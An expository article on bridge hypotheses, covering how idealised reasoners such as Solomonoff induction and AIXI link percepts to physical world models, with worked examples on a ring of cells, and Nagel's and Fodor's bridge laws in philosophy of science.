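# Bridge hypotheses: how a reasoner links what it perceives to its model of the physical world

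## What a bridge hypothesis is and why it was proposed

A bridge hypothesis is a claim about which physical events produce the data that a reasoner perceives. Those events can be outside the reasoner, like light falling on a lens, or inside its hardware, like a voltage change in a memory chip. Anyone who tests a theory of the physical world against observations relies on such a claim, usually without stating it. The term comes from work on idealised machine reasoners, where a designer has to state everything. Philosophers of science already had a related idea in the bridge principles that Ernest Nagel used to connect the vocabulary of one theory to that of another.

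A robot is in a room with a lemon on the table. Its camera writes to a register, a small block of memory, which now holds the code for yellow. Suppose the robot also has a complete physical description of the room and itself, which gives the position and motion of every particle and the laws they follow. From this it could calculate how light leaves the lemon, how much charge builds up in the camera's sensor, and what voltage each of the register's 24 memory cells settles at. It could equally well calculate the voltages of the 24 cells in a security camera by the door, which hold the code for grey. The calculation doesn't identify either set of cells as the source of the robot's data, and it doesn't include the word "yellow". To predict "my reading will be yellow", the robot has to add that its data come from the first register, and that sixteen cells at high voltage followed by eight at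 low voltage stand for yellow.

The reading "yellow" is a percept, an item of input data as the reasoner receives it. The particle description is a physical hypothesis and includes no percepts. The robot had to add a bridge rule, which maps physical states to percepts. The bridge hypothesis is the claim that this rule holds in this physical world, and it can be false. If a technician swaps the two cameras' cables overnight, the robot will read "grey" in the morning, and if it cannot doubt its bridge rule, it will have to conclude that the lemon has changed.

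### Predicting data without a world

The best-known mathematical ideal of learning from data leaves almost no room for such doubts. Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964, and it relies on a measure of simplicity called Kolmogorov complexity. Given a universal computer U, which can run any program, the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U produce x. A million alternating 0s and 1s have low complexity because a short loop can print them. The record of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity close to a million, because no much shorter program will print it. Choosing a different U changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x.

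Nate Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, sets out Solomonoff's problem as a game of turns. The universe consists of an agent and an environment, the environment sends one bit per turn, and the agent states a probability for the next bit. Solomonoff induction plays the game as follows. It starts with every program for U and gives a program p of length ℓ(p) the weight 2^(−ℓ(p)), so that each additional bit of length halves the weight. Whenever a bit arrives, it discards the programs that printed something else. The survivors then take a weighted vote on the next bit. If x is the data so far, and x1 is x followed by a 1, then

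M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x

P(next bit is 1, given x) = M(x1) / M(x)

Suppose, for example, that three programs remain, with lengths of 10, 12 and 13 bits. Their weights are in the ratio 8 : 2 : 1. If the 10-bit and 13-bit programs both print a 1 next and the 12-bit program prints a 0, the predictor gives 1 a probability of 9/11, or about 82%. If the next bit is actually 0, only the 12-bit program remains. The full calculation sums over infinitely many programs, and no computer can carry it out exactly.

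A reasoner must prefer some programs to others to learn from experience. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that a reasoner that treats all sequences as equally likely learns nothing, because every continuation remains as plausible as every other. Solomonoff's predictor favors short programs, and he proved in 1978 that its probabilities converge to the true ones if any computable probability rule generates the data. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, cite the general form of the bound, under which the predictor's total loss is at most proportional to the logarithm of 1 over the true rule's starting weight. With weights of 2^(−K), the bound is proportional to K, the true rule's complexity.

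A program's share of the vote depends only on its length and what it prints. Among the programs that match the robot's camera data, one may simulate the whole room, find the 24 cells and print their contents. Another may be a compact statistical model of camera images with no room in it at all. In the room-simulating program, the code that finds and reads the cells works as a bridge rule. A two-part formula can separate that code from the physics, but Solomonoff's own definition does not. The only bridge rule built into his definition is that the nth bit on the program's output tape is the nth percept, and no evidence can revise that rule.

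Not everyone regards the missing receiver as a defect. *Realism about the external world* (2026), an adversarial collaboration, sets out a view called algorithmic idealism, which starts from the observer's "self state" (roughly, everything the observer experiences and remembers at a moment) without placing it in a physical world. Universal induction then fixes the chances of the next self state. These chances should often come to look as if the observer lived in a computable external world with simple laws. The physical world is thus a conclusion from the data, and the question of which object in it receives the data can only come afterwards. People who have to build and repair a robot face that question early.

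In 2000 Marcus Hutter turned the predictor into an agent, AIXI. In each round AIXI performs an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Its hypotheses are programs that take in the actions so far and print percepts, again with more weight on the shorter ones. AIXI calculates the expected reward of every possible sequence of actions up to some horizon, performs the first action of the best sequence, and repeats the calculation when the next percept arrives. It is the standard example of a Cartesian agent, one that its designers model as separate from its environment and connected to it only by input and output channels. The label refers to René Descartes, who held that mind and body are distinct. Hutter himself accepts the label. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the original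 AIXI a Cartesian dualist and compare it to a person playing a video game who watches the screen and presses buttons but never suspects that the game is computing the player. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, find the same separation in traditional models of rational action generally.

### Cai's coloured tiles

Rob Bensinger developed the proposal to give reasoners explicit bridge hypotheses in a series of posts in 2013 and 2014 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. The posts built on ideas that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had first posted on Facebook. In the opening post, "Building Phenomenological Bridges", Bensinger introduces an imaginary AI named Cai, which receives colours in groups of four. The first group is cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta. After three more groups, Cai has to predict the fifth.

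Cai supposes that it lives in a grid of three by three tiles, each of them black, white or grey, and that fixed local laws change the tiles from one moment to the next. It takes itself to be the black tile in the middle. The four colours of a group, it supposes, come from the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order. Bensinger gives two hypotheses that fit all sixteen colours received so far:

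- Under Hypothesis A, black tiles look cyan, white tiles yellow and grey tiles magenta, in every direction. The laws of the grid are fiddly. Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, except that a white tile caught between a white and a grey one turns black; a black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile.
- Under Hypothesis B, the colours work the same way except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan, as if it were black. The laws then shrink to a single one: neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades.

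Hypothesis A has the simpler bridge rule and Hypothesis B the simpler physics. They differ on what the grid looks like now and which colours come next. Bensinger concludes that a reasoner has to weigh both kinds of complexity together, because a hypothesis could fit any experience if either kind went unpenalized. A reasoner that allowed unlimited bridge rules could conclude that the universe is a single apricot, with each atom tied separately to some complex experience. If it allowed only the simplest bridge rules, it would have to conclude that the universe consists of objects shaped exactly like Cai's experiences.

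Labeling the tiles in Cai's model cyan, yellow and magenta would not help, because a cyan tile in a hypothesis and a cyan patch in the data would still be different types of thing, and something would have to connect them. A designer could supply the connection as a fixed axiom. Bensinger objects on practical grounds that designers are not certain how a machine's percepts arise from its physics, and that the hardware may change later. So he wants the connecting rule to be a hypothesis whose probability can change with evidence.

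Bensinger (2014), in *Bridge Collapse*, then asks what happens to an agent without bridge hypotheses. He imagines two Turing machines, Alice the agent and Everett the environment. Each machine's output appears on the other's input tape, one bit at a time. Alice gives equal probability to four theories of Everett: he always writes 0, he always writes 1, he copies her last bit, or he inverts it. She writes a 1 and receives a 1, which leaves "always 1" and "copies" with a probability of one half each. This inference is sound, and more theories of the same form would let Alice handle more kinds of environment. But no theory of that form can represent Everett erasing Alice's work tape or crushing her, both of which a physical environment can do.

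In the same post, Cai becomes a pattern of many small tiles, with a sensor on its left side and a motor on its right. If its bridge hypothesis ties its colours to the sensor tiles, Cai can work out that an anvil landing on those tiles will end the colours, and that this would be bad for its goals. A Cartesian Cai might expect the colours to continue. Within a month, Bensinger applied the same reasoning to AIXI in "Solomonoff Cartesianism". AIXI's hypotheses may include programs that stop printing, but a program that fits the data so far and then stops needs extra bits for the instruction to stop. An agent whose data have never stopped has no evidence to justify the extra bits.

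A commenter on Bensinger's post immediately objected that an agent of the Alice type can represent its destruction as a state of the world that permanently ruins its chances of reward. A specialist on AIXI, replying anonymously to the later post, thought AIXI could represent death as a fixed black screen with the worst possible reward, which would work as well as representing it as no percepts at all. The specialist added that any learner, human or machine, may not know about anvils before the first one falls. These replies show that AIXI can represent something close enough to its own end, but whether it would predict that end is a separate question. People expect to die because they have watched what happens to bodies like theirs. Bensinger claims, in what he rightly called an informal argument, that a bridge hypothesis justifies the same inference, from facts about hardware in general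 to a prediction about one's own percepts.

### The problem as Soares stated it

Soares's report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to specify what a formal treatment of the problem already known as naturalized induction would have to contain. The problem is how a reasoner that is part of the physical world should form and weigh hypotheses about that world. In Solomonoff's game, the set of possible environments is all Turing machines, predictions are scored by the logarithm of the probability given to each actual bit, and the distribution over environments uses weights of 2^(−length). Soares looked for counterparts to the set, the score and the distribution when the environment computes the agent, and found none.

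The set of environments cannot be all Turing machines, because almost none of them contain the agent. It should be the ones that "embed" the agent, but nobody had a satisfactory definition of embedding. The set must also include the real world, whose physics may differ from what anyone expects. It is unclear how to score an agent once the environment can affect its internals and the boundary between agent and environment can move. Soares asks, for instance, whether an agent should get credit for building itself a new sensor. The distribution should favour simple worlds, but simplicity is harder to define for "possible realities" than for programs.

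A Solomonoff inductor also has a problem of size, because it handles every environment by being bigger than all of them. If an engineer restricts it to programs that are shorter than some length and run for at most t steps per turn, the inductor itself will need more than t steps per turn. Any world that contains the inductor will need more than t steps too, so the inductor would assign probability zero to its own existence.

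Soares's Heating Up game shows why an agent's location in its environment matters. A box holds ten prizes. The agent can take one, or it can try to crack the box and take all ten, which requires a very long computation. A thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent's hardware gets too hot. Hutter's framework cannot express this game because its environment responds only to the agent's actions, while the reward in the game also depends on the heat the agent gives off as it chooses. Scoring an agent in this game requires locating it in the environment as a physical object with a temperature.

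Later work has loosened the Cartesian boundary, but not quite this far. Wyeth and Hutter study a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions and percepts as one joint sequence. People had usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter show that the predictor can indeed fail to learn an environment that just repeats each action back, if an adversary picks the actions, but it is unknown whether the agent would ever pick such actions itself. Meulemans and colleagues build agents whose hypotheses are whole "universes" that include the agent. Each universe is a probability distribution over sequences of actions and percepts, so the agent is in it as a source of predictable actions, but there is no register or circuit board where a percept could be located. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had already gone furthest in embedding the agent in its environment in 2012, with a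 model in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that it assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence.

A reasoner with a physical hypothesis therefore still has to determine which physical system is the observer, which of that system's states are data, and how those states encode percepts. For the robot with the lemon, the observer might be the machine in the room, that machine together with a distant server that does its processing, or one of two identical machines. The data might be the voltages in the camera's register or the compressed contents of working memory a moment later. Even when the reasoner has identified the observer and the data correctly, the percept depends on the encoding. Sixteen high voltages followed by eight low ones mean yellow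 if the camera stores its colours in the order red, green, blue, but cyan if the order is blue, green, red.

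## How a bridge rule can be written down

A reasoner can test a bridge rule only if the rule is written in a form that makes predictions. One straightforward way to do this is to build each hypothesis from two programs. The world program, W, takes no input and generates a physical history, which is the state of everything in the modelled world at each moment. The bridge program, B, takes that history and returns a sequence of percepts. For the robot with the lemon, W computes the state of the whole room, including both cameras. B then picks out 24 memory cells, decodes their voltages and returns "yellow".

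### Weighing two programs together

Following Solomonoff, a designer can give each pair a starting weight that shrinks with its length:

weight of (W, B) = 2^(−(K(W) + K(B|W)))

K(B|W) is the length of the shortest program that produces the bridge rule B when given W as input. Having W can make this program much shorter. Without W, the program would have to spell out what a memory cell is, but if W already contains a numbered list of memory cells, the program only has to supply a number.

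The formula also counts bits of physics and bits of bridge equally, so one bit saved in the physics offsets one extra bit in the bridge. Suppose Cai's Hypothesis A needs 30 bits for the physics and 6 for the bridge, and Hypothesis B needs 12 and 15. The totals are 36 and 27, so Hypothesis B starts out 2^9, or 512, times as probable.

When percepts arrive, the reasoner updates by Bayes' rule. If x is the data so far, then

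P(W, B | x) = weight of (W, B) × P(x | W, B) / the same product summed over all pairs

If both programs are deterministic, P(x | W, B) is 1 when the output of B begins with x and 0 otherwise. Each percept therefore tests W and B together, and a failed prediction doesn't show which program is wrong.

Bensinger asked for a prior of this general kind but never worked one out. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) includes a dialogue between Bensinger and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. Xia complains that nobody has shown mathematically that preferring simple universes with simple bridges gives better results, and Bensinger's character admits that the worry is reasonable. The formula above is the simplest candidate, but nobody has proved that it is the right one.

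### A ring of eight cells

In a small example of this calculation, the world is a ring of eight cells, numbered 0 to 7, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step, each value moves one cell to the right, and the value in cell 7 moves to cell 0. W consists of this law and a starting pattern, here 00010111. The true bridge rule is that the percept equals the value in cell 3. That cell starts with a 1 and then receives the starting values of cells 2, 1, 0, 7, 6, 5 and 4, in that order. The percepts are therefore 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, and then repeat.

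Three bits are enough to name one of eight cells, and the address of cell 3 is 011. B must also specify how the bit translates into a percept. A 0 after the address means "report the bit as it is", 10 means "report the opposite", and 11 is reserved for introducing more complicated rules. "Cell 3" is therefore 0110, which is four bits, and "cell 3 inverted" is 01110, which is five. Given W, their starting weights are 1/16 and 1/32, so the odds are two to one in favor of "cell 3". The first percept is a 1, but "cell 3 inverted" predicted a 0, so its weight drops to zero.

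A reasoner that doesn't know the address starts with sixteen such rules, eight plain and eight inverted. The first percept eliminates eight of them, the second leaves four, and the third leaves two, "cell 3" and "cell 0 inverted". The fourth and fifth percepts eliminate neither, since both rules predict a 0 and then a 1. Over this stretch the reasoner gives "cell 3" a probability of two thirds, only because it is one bit shorter. The sixth percept is a 1, which eliminates "cell 0 inverted" because that rule predicts a 0, and leaves "cell 3", which predicts a 1.

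The update gives such a clear result only because W fixes the starting pattern. If the reasoner could also revise W, it could make "cell 3 inverted" fit the percepts by flipping all eight starting bits. It could also explain the same percepts with a frozen ring and a reader that moves leftward around it.

The bit counts also depend on the code. Another universal machine might have a very short command for "cell 0 inverted" and so give that rule a higher starting probability. As with complexity, changing the machine alters the number of wrong predictions about a computable sequence only by a constant, as *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) points out. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, notes that different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate. But a constant of ten bits would be more than twice the length of the whole bridge rule in the ring,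 so small differences in bits are meaningful only within one fixed code.

### Four formats for the rule

"Cell 3" is a fixed location, which works because only the pattern in the ring moves. A fixed-location rule takes the history and a set of coordinates, and returns the state W gives those coordinates at each tick. In a world with N places, specifying one takes about log₂ N bits, or about 30 bits for a billion places. If someone wheels the robot across the room, the rule returns the state of the air where the register used to be. If the register melts, the rule returns the state of the puddle, and it keeps returning values for as long as the world exists. A second camera added next to the old one lies outside the coordinates, so its data never appear among the predicted percepts.

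A rule can instead follow a physical object. It takes in the history, a description of the register at the start, and a criterion for what counts as the same register later, and it returns the register's state. The rule still works if the robot moves. When the register is gone, nothing meets the criterion and B can stop, so the reasoner can make the kind of forecast that Bensinger wanted Cai to make about the anvil. Repairs are harder to handle. If a technician replaces the memory chip, a rule that follows the original atoms stays with the old chip, while a rule that follows whatever chip is in a certain socket switches to the new one. The two rules agree on every percept before the repair, so the reasoner cannot use past data to choose between them. Neither rule covers an additional camera unless it already has a clause for new parts.

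Real sensors make mistakes, and under both formats so far, a single mistake can permanently eliminate the true hypothesis. A noisy rule replaces the exact translation with a likelihood, P(percept | physical state), which gives the probability of every possible percept in a given physical state. Suppose "cell 3" is true and the reader in the ring reports the wrong bit 10% of the time. "Cell 3" starts with odds of 2 to 1 over "cell 3 inverted". The first percept, a 1, has probability 0.9 under "cell 3" and 0.1 under its rival, so the odds rise ninefold to 18 to 1. A correct 0 raises them to 162 to 1. If a glitch then turns the third percept into a 1, the odds fall back to 18 to 1, and the next correct reading returns them to 162 to 1.

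No data can refute a rule that gives every binary percept a probability of one half, but that rule loses a full bit on each percept. "Cell 3" with the correct 10% error rate loses only about 0.47 bits per percept on average, so the one-half rule falls further behind as percepts accumulate.

A likelihood still needs another rule to pick out the state it applies to, so when the hardware moves, the noisy rule works only as well as that other rule. The noisy rule handles partial damage better than the exact formats do. For example, W might compute the chip's temperature, and B might let the error rate rise with it. After an upgrade to a cleaner sensor, a rule with an adjustable error rate can adapt, but one with a fixed 10% error rate will make the reasoner learn more slowly than it could.

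The last format locates the reasoner by its program instead of by an address. B takes in the history and the reasoner's own program, searches the history for every place where that program runs, and returns the inputs the program receives there. An engineer can carry the robot to another country or replace all of its chips with a different make, and B will still find it as long as the same program runs. If two computers run the program, B finds two streams of inputs and needs further bits to choose between them. The difficult upgrade for this format is a change of software. If the engineer adds a camera and the code to handle it, the original program may no longer run anywhere, and B would then have no percepts to return. B also needs a criterion for when a physical process counts as running a program, which is itself disputed. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel build their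 theory on the bridge transform, a mathematical operation that roughly determines which computations a physical universe executes, and they use it to locate the agent.

### Whether the rule has to be explicit

One can object that Solomonoff's predictor already does all this, since its sum includes programs like the room simulator, which run a W and feed its output to a B. Joining the two adds only a fixed number of bits. Conversely, if W may be any program, it can print the percepts itself and B can just copy them. Each prior therefore contains the other's hypotheses at nearly the same weight, and the two should end up with the same forecasts as long as the percepts come from a computable process that nobody disturbs.

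Xia makes the same case informally. Any reasoner that understands its own place in the world will presumably be computable, so AIXI's programs include that reasoner. If it predicts better, AIXI will come to rely on it.

Bensinger (2014), in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, concedes that explicit rules are awkward. Designers who permanently separate physical hypotheses from bridge hypotheses risk giving one kind the wrong complexity penalty. A scheme that suits one kind of brain might also fail to predict the new experiences that follow when someone extends its visual cortex onto new hardware. Bensinger defends the rules anyway, because perceptions and hypotheses do different jobs. If Cai had perceptions but no hypotheses, it would see colours and expect nothing. If it had hypotheses but no perceptions, its models of the world would never change. If it had both but no bridge, it would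 collect data that never changed its beliefs. A bridge can also connect two senses, as in Bensinger's example "I see yellow whenever I taste isoamyl acetate".

This argument shows that a reasoner must somehow compare its data with its hypotheses. Solomonoff's predictor does this by checking each program's output tape against the percepts, so the argument gives no reason to make the bridge a separate hypothesis. One reader of the post had already built a formalism without a separate bridge hypothesis. It starts from an innate model of reality that contains the bridging rules and maps every other hypothesis onto that model.

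*The Problem with AIXI* gives a better argument for explicit rules. Bensinger's character objects to the fixed rule that equates AIXI's percepts with a program's output, because it leaves AIXI unable to consider, for example, whether the "4" it senses is the same thing as the bits 000110100110 somewhere inside environment program number six. This objection goes too far if it is about translation, since a program can include its own decoder and AIXI considers programs with every possible decoder. But it holds for questions about the agent that reads the percepts. In a reply to a comment, Bensinger wrote that AIXI can entertain every physical hypothesis but not every indexical one, meaning a hypothesis about which thing in the world one is. A long program that prints percepts may well contain a W and a B, but nothing marks where one ends and the other begins. An agent that has only the whole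 program therefore cannot look up which cells supply its percepts and work out what would happen if someone unplugged them.

The participants also disagreed about which predictions would need shorter programs. Bensinger extended his point about the extra bits needed for stopping. He argued that every program that correctly reduces the agent to hardware has simpler competitors that make unphysical predictions about what happens after the hardware breaks. A commenter called Cyan expected the opposite, because a program that models how the world works would need extra code to exempt one lump of matter from the usual consequences of being smashed. Another commenter, itaibn0, answered that every candidate program already treats that lump as special, because it has to print only that lump's data.

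In the two-part formula, they were arguing about the length of B. A fixed-location rule keeps returning the state of the debris without extra code, while a rule that follows the register and then stops must include a stopping condition. Which is shorter overall depends on the world and the code, and nobody in the exchange counted the bits. Making the rules explicit doesn't settle the question either, because the two-part prior contains the same competing predictions at nearly the same weights. Settling it requires a further restriction on the allowed B, or more data.

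The data could come from other machines. A commenter called matheist imagined several copies of AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, in a room with cameras, mirrors and cables that let each copy see the others' percepts. The shortest program that accounts for a copy's data and its neighbours' data might well compute them all in the same way. If an anvil then falls on one copy and its data turn to garbage, the others have evidence about anvils in general. Another commenter objected that the survivors' data do not stop when a neighbour's do, so the accident is just one more percept. That is true, but sharing code shortens the program whether or not the survivors' data stop. Hutter seems to expect something similar without neighbours. Cole Wyeth, who discussed the anvil problem with him, reported in the same thread that Hutter doubted it would matter in practice, because an agent that watches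 its own hand through its camera will form a model of its hardware, except perhaps the part that produces and stores its actions.

### What containing a hypothesis guarantees

The defence of implicit bridges assumes that a mixture containing the right hypothesis will learn it. This assumption fails for the joint predictor that Wyeth and Hutter studied, when an adversary picks the actions in the environment that repeats each action back. Their paper is about the division between agent and environment and doesn't discuss bridge rules, but the same reasoning applies to them. It compares two ways to weigh hypotheses about a history of actions and percepts. One treats the policy and the environment separately and gives each combination of them the weight 2^(−K(policy)) × 2^(−K(environment)). The other is the universal mixture over joint histories, which the joint predictor uses. The joint mixture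 contains every combination that the divided one does, and gives each at least a fixed fraction of the weight it has there.

Joint prediction can never do much worse on whole histories. But an agent needs to predict percepts given its actions, and the guarantee does not hold for that task. In the copying environment, Hutter's original mixture over environments assigns the copying rule a fixed share from the start, so the probability it gives to the copied percepts never falls below that share. The joint mixture has no such lower bound, and its probability for the copied percepts falls toward zero on the adversary's sequences, which no program could generate.

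The missing probability goes to the case in which the sequence ends, not to the wrong bit. Solomonoff's raw weights always leave some probability for that case, and here it keeps recurring. If the predictor divides its probabilities for the next bit by their total, so that some next bit is certain, it learns the copying environment and every other deterministic one. Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

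Meulemans and colleagues remark that Joint AIXI was meant to illustrate failures, not to be a good design. It illustrates that containment guarantees learning only if the hypotheses cover the process that produces the whole history. AIXI is uncomputable but its hypotheses are computable, so none of them covers the process that produces its actions. A physical history that included AIXI's hardware would have the same problem, with or without a separate B.

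Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute removed this defect in 2015. They gave AIXI's hypotheses access to a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about what machines will output, even if those machines consult the oracle themselves. The resulting agent is no harder to compute than its hypotheses, so it can treat itself as one more process to learn about. Wyeth and Hutter call this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated, but it still assumes unlimited computing power, and they don't know how such an agent would handle improvements to itself. The agent also still receives its percepts as symbols on a fixed channel.

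### Adding a sensor

*Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* names only one candidate for avoiding bridges, updateless decision theory. An updateless agent never revises its hypotheses. It knows its own source code and considers complete policies, each of which assigns an output to every possible input. For each policy, it tries to prove what a given world model would contain if its code implemented that policy. Anything in the model whose behaviour depends logically on the code's output is in effect part of the agent. The agent finds these parts through its proofs, so nobody has to specify where it is in the model.

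In the comments under *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, one supporter suggested that Bensinger was describing a solved problem. Another argued that, in the anvil case, the agent would calculate that the anvil removes many of the structures that depend on its output, and would count this as a loss unless its preferences were very strange. The agent could also see the value of building a faster copy of itself, since more of the world would then depend on its decisions.

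Yudkowsky agreed that the theory might answer part of the question, but he asked how the agent would identify processes equivalent to itself inside a world model, especially if they encode their inputs differently. The agent should recognise that a choice made for one encoding is also a choice for the others, and nobody had built a mathematical reasoner that could do this. He also asked what happens when someone adds a sensor, since the theory's equation ranges over policies for a set of possible inputs that the designer fixes in advance. The supporter proposed a preprocessor that converts all sensory data to a digital format before it reaches the agent, and saw no need for a movable boundary around the senses. Yudkowsky found it more natural to give an AI a bridge hypothesis and let it treat any event in its memory as an observation.

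An explicit bridge has a practical advantage when the engineer plugs in a second camera. The robot can keep W, including everything it has learned about the room and the lemon, and search only for a new B that covers both registers. It could start the search before the camera delivers any data, because W already describes the cable and the part of memory it leads to.

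## Bridge laws in the philosophy of science and of mind

The robot's search for a new bridge program has an older counterpart in physics. Nineteenth-century physicists wanted to derive the laws of heat from the mechanics of moving particles, but the laws of heat used the term "temperature" and the mechanics did not. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Nagel set out what such a derivation requires. Philosophers of mind later asked whether bridge laws could also connect brain activity to thoughts and sensations.

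### How a gas law follows from mechanics

Nagel's main example is the Boyle–Charles law for an ideal gas, pV = NkT. Here p is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules and T the absolute temperature, and k is a constant, 1.38 × 10^(−23) joules per kelvin. The derivation treats the gas as a swarm of tiny elastic balls that obey Newton's laws. In a cubical box with sides of length L, a ball of mass m that bounces back and forth between two opposite walls at speed v gives one of them a push of 2mv every 2L/v seconds. The average force on that wall is therefore mv²/L. Nagel adds a statistical assumption, roughly that a molecule is equally likely to be at any place and to move in any direction. Adding up the forces from all N molecules and dividing by the area of the wall then gives

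pV = (2/3) × N × (mean kinetic energy of a molecule)

Suppose a one-litre flask of helium has a pressure of 100,000 pascals. Then pV is 100 joules, and the molecules' kinetic energy adds up to 150 joules. If someone warms the sealed flask until the pressure reaches 110,000 pascals, the total rises to 165 joules. All of this follows from mechanics, but none of it predicts what a thermometer will read. For that, the physicist has to add a postulate:

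mean kinetic energy of a molecule = (3/2) × k × T

With this postulate, the gas law follows. If the thermometer read 300 kelvin at the start, it should now read 330.

Nagel drew two formal conditions from such cases. Connectability requires assumptions that relate every term missing from the more basic theory, such as "temperature", to terms in that theory. Derivability requires that the laws of the other science follow logically from the basic theory and these assumptions. Connectability does not guarantee derivability. A physicist can replace one expression with the other in any law if the assumption has the form "temperature is T if and only if mean energy is E", but the replacement can fail if the assumption only allows temperature to be inferred from energy.

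A reasoner that predicts its percepts needs less than Nagel wanted. The robot needs a rule from register states to readings, and several states can give the same reading. It has to consider all the states that could have produced a reading only when it reasons backwards, from "yellow" to the state of the world.

### Definition, identity or empirical law

Nagel considered three possible statuses for the postulate about temperature. It could be true because of what the words mean, a convention that physicists adopt by decree, or a factual hypothesis. He ruled out the first because people can understand the statement that a glass of milk is at 10°C without knowing anything about molecules.

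He refused to classify the postulate once and for all as a convention or a hypothesis. If it is the only link between the molecular theory and laboratory measurements, nobody can test it, since the only way to find the molecules' mean energy is to read a thermometer and apply the postulate. But physicists can also link other parts of the theory to measurements of viscosity or heat flow, and calculate the mean energy from those. They can then compare the result with the value they get from the thermometer and the postulate, which makes the postulate a testable hypothesis.

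Nagel also considered the objection that temperature is now defined as mean molecular energy, so the derivation needs no extra postulate. He answered that it still needs one, because the old gas law concerns the quantity that thermometers measure, and the claim that this quantity corresponds to the newly defined one is not true by definition. Relabelling Cai's tiles with colour names failed for the same reason.

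The robot's bridge rule combines convention and fact. Engineers could have chosen a different colour code, but which register supplies the robot's data is a matter of fact.

Even a factual postulate about temperature and mean energy could mean either that the two always occur together or that they are the same property. The philosopher Jerry Fodor explained why the difference matters in *Special Sciences* (1974). If bridge laws state only correlations, someone can accept all of them and still hold that mental events reliably accompany physical events without being physical events, whereas identities rule this out. No measurement can distinguish the two interpretations, because both predict the same thermometer readings and the same reports of pain.

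### Fodor's objection from money

Fodor argued mainly against the idea that every science outside physics will reduce to physics through bridge laws. His example was Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. When two coins have the same face value, people spend the one with less precious metal and hoard the other. Fodor granted that every monetary exchange is a physical event. But some exchanges involve strings of shell beads, others dollar bills, and others a signature on a cheque. A physical description that covered them all would be an enormous list of alternatives joined by "or".

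Such a list might be accurate, but Fodor denied that it could be a law. It would have to cover every possible kind of money, and nothing in physics groups those kinds together. He compared it to joining two laws. Sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and friction causes heat, but it is not a law that sunlight-or-friction causes carbohydrates-or-heat. He expected psychology to be like economics because of what philosophers call multiple realization: nervous systems may achieve the same mental function in different ways, and suitably built machines might achieve it without neurons.

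Fodor kept the weaker claim that each particular mental event is some physical event, which he called token physicalism. In place of bridge laws, he allowed true generalizations that link a psychological kind to a list of alternative physical kinds. This explains why the laws of psychology have exceptions. If one physical kind on the list lacks the usual physical effects, the psychological law fails in that case, although no law of physics does.

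Some philosophers accept that different physical properties can realize the same higher-level property, but deny that this blocks reduction. One reply is to identify the higher-level property with the whole list of physical properties that can realize it. Another, which David Lewis suggested and Jaegwon Kim developed, is to reduce the property separately for each species. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* explains, pain in general may match no single kind of neural activity, while human pain matches one kind, lizard pain another and octopus pain a third.

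In *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010) defend Nagel's account of how one theory reduces to another. They argue that the standard objections either disappear on closer inspection or raise substantive philosophical questions without refuting the account. They adopt Kenneth Schaffner's amendment, under which a physicist need only derive a corrected version of the old theory that closely resembles the original, as van Basshuysen (2014) explains in *Nagelian Reduction and Coherence*. They take bridge laws to be factual claims, but don't require them to be laws in Fodor's demanding sense. This removes much of the force of Fodor's objection, since he granted that the lists could be true.

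In a later paper, *Confirmation and reduction* (2011), the same three philosophers used probability theory to show that once a bridge links the molecular theory to the thermal one, support for either raises the probability of the other. A reasoner with a world program and a bridge program benefits in the same way. It can use a law learned from laboratory reports to improve its forecast of its own camera data, and it can use that data as evidence against the law.

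Franklin (2026), in *Against Rigour*, finds this defence less convincing, pointing out that even the textbook relation between temperature and mean kinetic energy fails for solids. The heat capacity of a cold insulating solid is easiest to calculate by treating its vibrations as a gas of particle-like units called phonons. Each phonon is a vibration of the whole lattice, so no atom or group of atoms is a phonon. Physicists can derive phonons from the atomic description. Franklin counts this as a sound reduction, but he finds no bridge law in it that pairs a term in one theory with a term in the other.

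His objection counts against a dictionary of paired terms, but a bridge program has more freedom. It can take the state of the whole lattice, apply the mathematical transformation that separates the vibrations, and return their strengths. It could similarly recover a robot's image data from a compressed memory in which no cell corresponds to any one pixel, though these computations make the program longer.

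### Sensation as the logarithm of a stimulus

Gustav Fechner, a German physicist, tried to measure the relation between the physical world and sensation in his *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860). He started from Ernst Weber's finding that people notice a difference between two weights only if it is at least a roughly fixed fraction of the weight. If the fraction is 2%, someone holding 100 grams can just notice an increase to 102 grams, while someone holding 1,000 grams needs an increase to 1,020.

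Fechner counted these just noticeable steps as equal units of sensation. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.02, so the number of steps between a starting weight I₀ and a weight I is

steps = log(I / I₀) / log(1.02)

It takes 35 steps to get from 100 grams to 200, and another 35 to get from 200 to 400. Adding 100 grams to a 100-gram weight therefore increases sensation by 35 units, but adding 100 grams to a 200-gram weight increases it by only about 20. Fechner's general rule is that sensation grows as the logarithm of the stimulus.

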